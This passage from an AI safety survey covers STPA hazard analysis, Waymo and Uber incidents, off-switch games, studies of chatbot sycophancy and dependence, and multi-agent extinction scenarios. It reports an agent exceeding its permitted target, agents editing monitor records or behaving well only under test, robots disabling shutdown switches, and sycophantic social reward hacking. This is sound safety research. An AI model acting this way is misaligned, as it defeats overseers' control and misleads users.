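Leveson and John Thomas turned the theory into a method called System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three kinds of machine learning. One was linear regression, a simple statistical method, in a program under development in the Netherlands. The program was meant to warn doctors of possible sepsis in a premature baby before they suspected it themselves.

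The analyst begins by listing losses and hazards and drawing a boundary around the parts of the system that someone can change. For the sepsis alarm, the losses included a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and the patient's loss of privacy. A misdiagnosis was one of the hazards.

The next part is the control structure, in which every controller, whether a person, an organisation or a program, has a way of making decisions and a model of what it controls, called its process model. When doctors may ignore the alarm, they are in control and the alarm is feedback, but when the hospital requires them to act on it, the same software controls them.

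In the third step, the analyst asks whether each control action could lead to a hazard if it happens, doesn't happen, or happens at the wrong time. Rismani and colleagues found one such unsafe control action in data preparation, where the team might choose medical measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these measurements could score very well on past records, but in use it would warn doctors about sepsis they already suspected.

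Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could produce each unsafe action. A doctor may not understand what set off the alarm, or the people who train the model may have no way to report problems to those who collected the data. Each scenario leads to a safety requirement, such as having a clinician check the choice of measurements.

The other two systems were a reinforcement learning program that would set insulin doses without a person approving each one, and the text-to-image generators that some artists use to sketch scenes for videos. After drawing nine control diagrams, Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA needed only a few adaptations for AI. One was a broader list of losses, since an image generator can make artists' work less varied without injuring anyone. Missing feedback between teams was a problem in all three cases. A boundary around the model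 alone was of limited use, because developers choose the data and the network's design but don't control what the model learns.

The study is good evidence that people can apply STPA to AI, but it doesn't show that using it prevents harm. The researchers did the analyses themselves and didn't compare STPA with a rival method, and none of the systems they analyzed was an agent. They also acknowledge that control and feedback are better suited to describing a chain of command than colleagues who reach a decision together.

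### A construction closure on Route 101

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) places the closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and mentions a separate incident involving Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard, and on 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It said no collisions or injuries had resulted, Fortune reported.

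These facts are enough to start an analysis. The main loss would be the death or injury of a road worker, a police officer or a passenger. The DMV has described the main hazard, which is a car in a zone where people and equipment are at work. The system boundary should include the DMV as well as the cars, because it sets the conditions under which they drive. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Another hazard involves police "traffic breaks", in which patrol cars hold traffic back. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a viral clip of a Waymo car trying to pass one.

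| Controller | Control action | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Continues along the road | A construction crew has closed it |
| Driving software | Tries to pass the cars ahead | They are police cars holding traffic back |
| Waymo | Sends driverless cars onto freeways | Its corrections haven't stopped the incursions |
| DMV | Permits driverless freeway driving | It lacks evidence that the corrections work |

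We know only in hindsight that the corrections made after May were inadequate. But the last two rows would have prompted Waymo and the DMV to decide in advance what evidence they needed before freeway driving resumed.

An analyst would need Waymo's data to work out the loss scenarios. The software might have missed the cones, or detected them but misjudged which lanes they closed. Waymo might have tested its corrections only on closures like those in May. The DMV could act without knowing which explanation was right, because keeping driverless cars off freeways removes the hazard there. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company can still test on freeways with trained specialists.

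Waymo had published a very favourable safety figure less than two months earlier. Its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to the company's statement in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The two numbers imply how many crashes there were:

expected with human drivers = 841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026

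Waymo's crashes ≈ 1,026 − 841 = 185

This figure counts losses, but a car in a construction closure is a hazard. An incursion that hurts nobody adds nothing to the 185. Even if each of the three cars had injured someone and those crashes had been counted, the total would have risen only to 188, and the reduction would still round to 82%. A rate averaged over all driving can therefore be accurate and still give almost no information about a rare situation.

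There is also independent evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. To judge how the cars handle construction sites, a researcher would need to know how many closures they encountered and how many they entered, along with the same figures for human drivers, who also enter closures by mistake. But a software fault, unlike one driver's mistake, may affect every car that runs the same software.

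### "Concrete Problems" and real accidents

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate its five problems. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe reexamined those problems using a set of real incidents. They found that the original vocabulary covered a range of the failures, but they thought researchers needed a broader, sociotechnical account to understand how AI systems and their safety mechanisms fail or succeed in practice.

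A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates the difference. An Uber self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Distributional shift describes part of what went wrong, since Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. Scalable oversight describes another part, because the person behind the wheel wasn't watching the road.

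Federal investigators also looked at Uber's decisions. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and it had done too little to check that operators were paying attention. Different decisions might have saved Herzberg even if the software had been no better at recognising pedestrians.

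Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the crash as an example of a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. People who only monitor a machine tend to lose track of what it's doing, so a company creates a hazard when it relies on them as a backup. The original paper treated oversight as a problem of giving an agent enough information about what people wanted, but in Uber's car it was also a problem of staffing and job design.

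### Benchmarks as tests of components

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), by Joshua Kroll and three co-authors, applies this reasoning to the whole field. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), in which he attacked car makers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads instead of the design of their cars.

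Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmarks for bias, robustness or alignment measure a component. Good results are necessary for responsible design, but they don't establish that a system is safe. Kroll and colleagues go further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who allowed that a few harms could be properties of a model. They also distinguish safety from reliability, since more accurate face recognition, for example, can make surveillance more complete.

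One of their cases is the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The power station put off a planned safety test for many hours because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their quotas. A late shift ended up running the test and didn't recognise the dangerous condition the delay had created. Operators insisted afterwards they had followed procedure. According to Kroll and colleagues, investigators found no specific component failure, and the accident came from interactions between parts that worked as their designers had imagined. The government had also pushed the industry to build reactors quickly, and the industry had played down the risks.

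But Chernobyl is also evidence for testing components. Inserting the reactor's control rods should have slowed the reaction, but the graphite on the rods could briefly speed it up. Engineers had observed this effect in a test at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, three years before the disaster, but the Soviet nuclear industry didn't correct the defect in time.

A benchmark is similarly of little use if a company's leaders can release a product that fails it. Kroll and colleagues point to the "error budget", an amount of failure that engineers at large technology companies agree in advance to allow in a service. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that time, the company delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to explain why. The comparison is imperfect, since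 an error budget permits some failures, while safety engineers try to prevent the losses they have defined.

### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues see more value in testing models, and want upstream tests of a general model to inform downstream assessments of a specified use. The downstream assessments are necessary because the same machine can pose different risks in different places. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

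Upstream results are hard to interpret without such a setting. Engineers may require that a dangerous failure occur less than once in a million hours, while tests of language models have found attacks that succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues note that whether such a success rate is acceptable depends on what the model is used for.

They suggest treating distributional shift and the other "concrete problems" as prompts for downstream analysts. Someone assessing a self-driving car developed in France could ask whether German road signs have the same meanings and sizes, and whether the car can detect them from the same distance. The proposal is still speculative, but it would give the alignment community's general categories a use in assessing particular products.

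Safety engineers also have experience with protections that fail together. Suppose a chatbot has two filters, each of which misses 1% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmful requests

If the second filter misses half of whatever the first one misses, the combined miss rate is 0.5%, 50 times the 0.01% expected if their mistakes were independent. Two filters built from the same model, or trained on the same data, may well make the same mistakes. McDermid and colleagues raise this objection to proposals for using one AI to confirm that another is safe.

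### When nobody has specified the use

STPA starts with a stated use and a list of losses, and a general-purpose model has neither. Some standards let car engineers analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. A member of McDermid's team advised on an electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, the rear axle and both front wheels, or only the rear. Analysing all these possibilities was harder than analysing an actual design, and a language model has far more uses than a motor.

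The losses an analyst lists depend on the system's stated use. Rismani and colleagues chose to study image generators used for storyboarding, so their list covered creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, with no separate entry for people who might appear in fake sexual images. An analyst who started with harassment would have put those people first, even for the same model. *Unsafe at any AUC* acknowledges the danger that a detailed analysis may persuade people that a system is safe when the analysis covers only what the analysts included.

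One way around the problem is to analyse the developer instead of the model's eventual uses. The loss might be mass deaths in an attack that the model helped to plan, and the hazard would be a capable model that attackers can use without effective safeguards. The developer's control actions include releasing the model, limiting access and protecting the weights. Its feedback includes capability evaluations, and releasing the model before the evaluators had finished would be an unsafe control action. McDermid and colleagues compare dangers such as stolen weights to an aircraft engine that breaks apart and cuts fuel, power and hydraulic lines. Such dangers can affect many uses of the model at once, so analysing any single use is not enough.

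This kind of analysis can't show whether a particular hospital's chatbot is safe. The hospital still needs its own analysis, but may lack the information to do one. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee telling a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, a second company's software classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and the passing complaint ends in a formal report. Each organisation usually sees only the components it manages, so perhaps none can draw the whole control structure.

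Even a complete STPA lists hazards without estimating how large the risks are. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, propose adjusting the usual estimates of likelihood and harm by a factor between 0 and 2. The factor is below 1 if the software, its operators and the organisation work well together, and above 1 if they don't. It would reflect considerations like operators' training and the organisation's safety culture, which leaves a great deal to the analyst's judgement.

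### Risks from systems that don't exist yet

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" itself and about "hypothetical future inventions", especially when these distract from how risk arises in real systems. They think an influential movement concerned with existential risk has ignored the lessons of safety science. They also want AI safety to focus on present harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities.

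Kroll and colleagues' methods give them less reason to exclude the future than they suggest. Engineers analyse designs before anyone builds them, partly because changes are cheaper then. Kroll and colleagues also count limited imagination among the causes of disaster and recommend "premortems", in which a team supposes that its project has failed and lists possible reasons.

Some of the feared systems also have present-day versions. When GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's test, it had a harness, permissions and people in charge of it, all of which an analyst could diagram. In such an analysis, the loss might be that operators can no longer stop an agent, and one hazard would be that the agent can edit the records its monitor reads. A developer can check for that hazard now, whatever it expects from later models.

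A capable agent could undermine the analysis by behaving well only when it detects a test, which would corrupt the feedback its controllers depend on. People also corrupt feedback. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could lower the value of its bonds, the bank's risk staff changed the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. An analyst using STPA would look for misleading feedback of either kind.

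Kroll and colleagues can reasonably ask anyone who warns about future AI to specify the system, its controllers and the loss. They chose to set risks from future AI aside as a matter of priorities, and someone who studies whole systems could just as consistently include them.

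## What does studying the interaction between people and AI reveal?

An engineer who draws a control structure puts a machine and the person supervising it in separate boxes. Researchers who study interaction look at what passes between them and how each changes the other. Alignment theorists began studying interaction by modeling it mathematically as a two-player game, while psychologists and computer scientists began by giving people chatbots and measuring what happened.

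### A game with a hidden goal

The agents of early alignment theory knew their own utility functions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave that knowledge to a person instead. In their game, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world. The human knows θ, a parameter that fixes how good each outcome is for her. The robot starts with only a probability for each value that θ might have. Both players receive the same reward, and together they try to maximise:

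E[Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, hₜ is the human's action, aₜ is the robot's action and r is the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The robot's reward depends on what the human wants rather than on a designer's description of it, but the robot has to work out θ from her actions.

This gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot might take this for a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understands the hint will make 50 of each, worth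 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

What the robot should infer from the two staples depends on what the person would have done if her preferences had been different. For this reason, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the robot's beliefs as depending on her entire strategy and not just on the action the robot observes. A theorist therefore can't find the best robot without also considering the person.

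For years, researchers could solve only small games of this kind, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the method to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### When a robot should let itself be switched off

The same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human stop it. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting is worth:

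0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the human never makes mistakes, she allows the plan when it's good and stops it when it's bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot would give up as much as 4 to keep the switch working, an incentive that the balanced rewards in "Corrigibility" failed to provide.

This result depends on treating the human as a player whose choice depends on the robot's plan. If she pressed the switch half the time regardless of the plan, deferring would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning. The agent in the earlier shutdown example disabled its switch for the same reason, since its operators had a fixed 20% chance of pressing it.

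Real people fall somewhere between lightning and perfection. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

With a 30% error rate, deferring is worth 3. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the robot does better by ignoring her. The 40% threshold equals the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot that was 90% sure of its plan should defer only to someone who errs less than 10% of the time. So the same robot might defer to one owner and override another, and we could not tell which it would do by inspecting the robot alone.

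A flat error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They also accept that overriding a person is sometimes right, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasises that a robot has less reason to let a human switch it off when it is very certain of its plan and knows that she is irrational. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless.

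The theory also takes θ as fixed and assumes the robot does not influence the human's error rate. Suppose the robot is so agreeable that the human comes to approve every plan. Deferring to her is then worth 2, the same as if there were no switch. The switch still works and she is free to press it, but it no longer protects her. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing AI affects people's judgement in this way.

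### Good advice that doesn't get through

The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues showed that a person and a model together can do far worse than the model alone. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, and each of the four groups gave 600 responses. People in the control group mostly searched the internet or relied on what they already knew, yet their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of chatbot users. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

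Users left out symptoms, but information was also lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

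Exam scores didn't predict any of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. A written test can still capture some effects of what people say. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a result from the ChatGPT Health study about written cases in which friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the recommendation much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care.

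The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were healthy people acting out a script. Someone with a real headache might describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are afraid.

### Emotional reliance

A single conversation can't show whether people come to depend on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a 28-day experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

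For the same amount of daily use, people who had the engaging voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed (a regression coefficient of −0.11 on a five-point scale). But the advantages of voice faded among people who used it for longer. More daily use went with more dependence (0.10), more loneliness (0.03 on a four-point scale) and less contact with other people (−0.05 on a scale from 0 to 5).

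Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the voice and the topic. Participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the long conversations rather than the reverse. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the change. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished the study.

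In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Even among heavy users of the voice feature, most rarely or never showed a given cue, such as seeking support or expressing affection. An average over all users would have hidden the top tenth, who showed the cues regularly, including a few people who showed them in more than half of their conversations.

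Later studies differ on how far the problem extends. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study with OpenAI in which five minutes a day of personal conversation over 28 days reduced people's preference for human support by 10.3% and raised their preference for AI support by 11.6%. It argues that this shift often happens unintentionally, while people are using a chatbot for ordinary tasks. In an earlier experiment described in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for five weeks. They reported more attachment to it, but neither they nor a comparison group of 60 reported more dependency. A small effect could easily go undetected in groups of that size.

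*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the AI companion service Character.AI for about a year. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use the service. Together, these studies give more reason to worry about a minority of heavy users than about the typical user.

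One way to get stronger evidence is to vary the strength of a chatbot's behaviour experimentally. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) steered a model's internal features to change how strongly it sought a relationship with its user, and measured the effects on the people who used it. Participants had 20 daily sessions, and the effects on their preferences varied with the strength of the steering and with time.

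### Agreement, delusion and loss of autonomy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring it in 11 models. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these writers had, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

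The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who used a less agreeable one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality. The version published in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

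A tester could have found the excessive agreement without recruiting anyone, but it took human participants to show that the agreement made people less willing to apologise and that people liked it. This preference is a problem for developers who use customers' ratings in training, because the ratings reward the harmful behaviour.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems in 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. All three versions had the same weights and differed only in the set-up around them. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to seek advice from the AI relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also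 less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70.

These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic chatbot had no measurable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or their intellectual humility. The conversations also concerned questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where agreement was likely to matter most. In a separate test, though, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users pick a style probably wouldn't solve the problem.

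A chatbot's agreement can do more damage when the user is forming a false belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for example by describing an idea as worth billions. Because the logs were selected for delusional spirals, they can't show how common such spirals are or whether the users would have become deluded without the chatbot.

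*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulation to isolate the cause of delusional spiraling. The simulated user updates beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. In 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, severe delusion was very rare with an impartial chatbot and became more common as sycophancy increased.

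A small calculation shows how a careful reasoner can go wrong. Suppose a user thinks an idea is as likely to be true as false, and believes that a chatbot agrees with true ideas 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. Each time it agrees, the odds that the idea is true go up by a factor of:

0.8 / 0.2 = 4

If the user treats five agreements as independent evidence, the odds rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the user is 99.9% sure. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, those agreements carry no information. The user's arithmetic is correct, but the user is wrong about how the chatbot behaves. A developer could make the chatbot less agreeable, or the user could learn to discount its agreement.

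*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how often conversations with AI go badly in ordinary use. The researchers used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, people asked for complete romantic messages, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending, and apparently sent them word for word. Some later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

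Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In separate data from users who had sent feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average.

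Most of these figures measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had adopted and acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and a Claude model graded the conversations, although over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. There is also evidence that people keep some independence. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

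### Making the relationship the object

Three proposals would make this kind of evidence central to AI safety. In 2024, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues argued for "human interaction evaluations", which test what happens when people use a model. An evaluator identifies a possible harm, describes who would use the model and for what, and then chooses what to measure. To study overreliance, for example, an evaluator might give people a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and count how often they accept its mistakes. This proposal shifts testing from the model alone to the interaction, but it doesn't specify what a good relationship between a person and an AI would be.

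Hua Shen and colleagues proposed "bidirectional alignment" the same year, after reviewing more than 400 papers. Most alignment research tries to adapt AI to people. Shen and colleagues wanted equal attention to helping people understand AI, judge its output critically and adjust to working with it. In the medical case, a developer would train the model to ask about missing symptoms, while schools or clinics taught people what to tell it and when to doubt it. But a company could then blame badly prepared users for faults in its product, as car makers once blamed drivers.

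"Socioaffective alignment", proposed by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues in 2025, departs furthest from the assistance game because it rejects the idea that a person's goals stay fixed while the machine learns them. Phang and colleagues describe it as requiring AI to fit the changing social and psychological world that it helps create for its user. Kirk and colleagues worry most about "social reward hacking". A chatbot trained on approval could raise its reward by flattering the people who give that approval, much as the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems" could raise its reward by covering its camera.

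This makes the aim harder to define. If a lonely person enjoys a chatbot's company today but would have more friends next year without it, a chatbot that provides that company may do harm, while one that withholds it makes a decision that arguably belongs to the user. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, so even a well-meaning AI can disempower someone by substituting its judgement for theirs. A developer could follow that principle by training a chatbot to ask what the user thinks before giving its own view. The principle gives less guidance when the user has thought about it and still wants flattery.

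### Slow studies and simulated users

Developers release new models every few months, but experiments with people can take years to appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in 2026, when all three models they tested were out of date. Most of that delay came after data collection, which took less than eight weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their five studies between January and April 2026 and released the results in May. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting staff time. Long studies cost more. Fang and colleagues paid participants $100 each for completing theirs, or about $98,000 in total.

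Tests with simulated users would be faster and cheaper than studies with people. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) recommends testing with simulated patients before running human studies. It reports that on 60 difficult cases, trainee doctors questioning a simulated patient reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, compared with 27% for language models, and needed 40% fewer turns. Because both questioned the same simulated patient, the comparison gives some evidence of how well each asks questions.

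Simulated users are a limited guide to how real people would respond to a model. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far above the human figure. They were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Scenarios in which simulated patients struggled to choose a course of action were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. Better simulations may narrow the gap, but researchers will need human data to check. Simulations are even less useful for studying loneliness or dependence, because a simulated user has no real friendships that could weaken.

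Researchers can keep human studies useful for longer by testing a behaviour instead of a product. Ibrahim and colleagues used an already old 2024 version of GPT-4o, but they controlled how much it agreed with people, so their result estimates the effect of that agreement. When a new model comes out, a developer can spend an afternoon measuring how sycophantic it is and use the earlier study to judge how much that matters. This works only while the new model resembles the old one in other respects. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots began every session with no memory of the last, whereas AI products increasingly remember what users have told them.

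## What changes when the object is many agents together?

Most research on interaction studies one person using one machine. But companies are starting to connect agents to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes a new employee and asks other agents to set up the person's computer access and pay. Agents that work for rival companies may also meet, as buyer and seller or as drivers on the same road. Even if each agent does exactly what its owner wants, the result could be bad for both owners or for other people. Some alignment researchers therefore concluded that a single agent was too small a unit, even for studying the catastrophes that worried them.

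### From one mind to many services

Early theorists pictured advanced AI as a single agent maximising expected utility. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that they had borrowed this picture from an idealised model of human decision-makers. He started instead from how people make AI and what they use it for.

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a talk from January 2019, Drexler reasoned that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so engineers can automate it too, which speeds up the making of new AI. Eventually, AI services cover every task people can do, including developing new services when somebody needs them. For Drexler, this ability to develop new services provides what others expected from a general agent. Such services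 might include agents, but no agent has to run the rest.

A company could then design a drug by using one service to search past research and another to propose molecules, without any machine having the goal of designing the drug. Safety would depend on how people combined the services. Language models fit this picture imperfectly, because one network can perform thousands of different tasks. Drexler later wrote that the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted well.

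In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed a research field for situations in which several parties could all gain by working together but can't easily do so. They called alignment a "vertical" problem, because a person, the principal, has authority over the machine, and used "horizontal" for problems involving several principals whose wishes all count. Cooperative AI takes those wishes as given and studies how people and machines that want different things can reach a result that suits them better.

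Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had neglected this question because its famous successes were in games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games are rare. If two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the vast majority the players share some interest. Yet 10% to 15% of the multi-agent work cited in machine learning papers dealt with pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

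The proposed remedies include commitments and institutions. For instance, a driver in heavy traffic might let another driver cut across the lane, but only if the other driver can commit to moving on instead of staying in it. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that skills that help a group cooperate can help it exclude or coerce outsiders.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher, applied this way of thinking to human extinction in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its main story, competing companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do nearly all their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

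The most automated firms close deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they supply each other with materials, buildings and robots, and need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. People get cheap goods and generous severance pay, so courts have little harm to consider. Regulators lose track of the firms once the firms stop using ordinary currencies. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

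Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter countries relax theirs. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. It's robust because it continues even if someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter which participant carries out which step. The process here is competition, which eliminates slower ways of producing things, including people. As in an accident where no component breaks, an investigator could examine every machine and find none that was mainly responsible.

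The variations make the idea clearer, but they aren't independent evidence for it. All of them assume that competition will keep pushing people out and that nobody will manage to stop it.

Critch considered interventions on agents and interventions on processes both valuable and arguably necessary. The essay compares the agent-focused and process-focused accounts to chemistry and biology, which both describe a human body. An intervention on agents might give every machine a strong preference against pushing people aside, while an intervention on the process might reduce the pressure to compete or change the rules under which firms deal with one another. Some robust processes are also worth encouraging, such as competition between organisations to find better ways of regulating AI.

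### Christiano's objection

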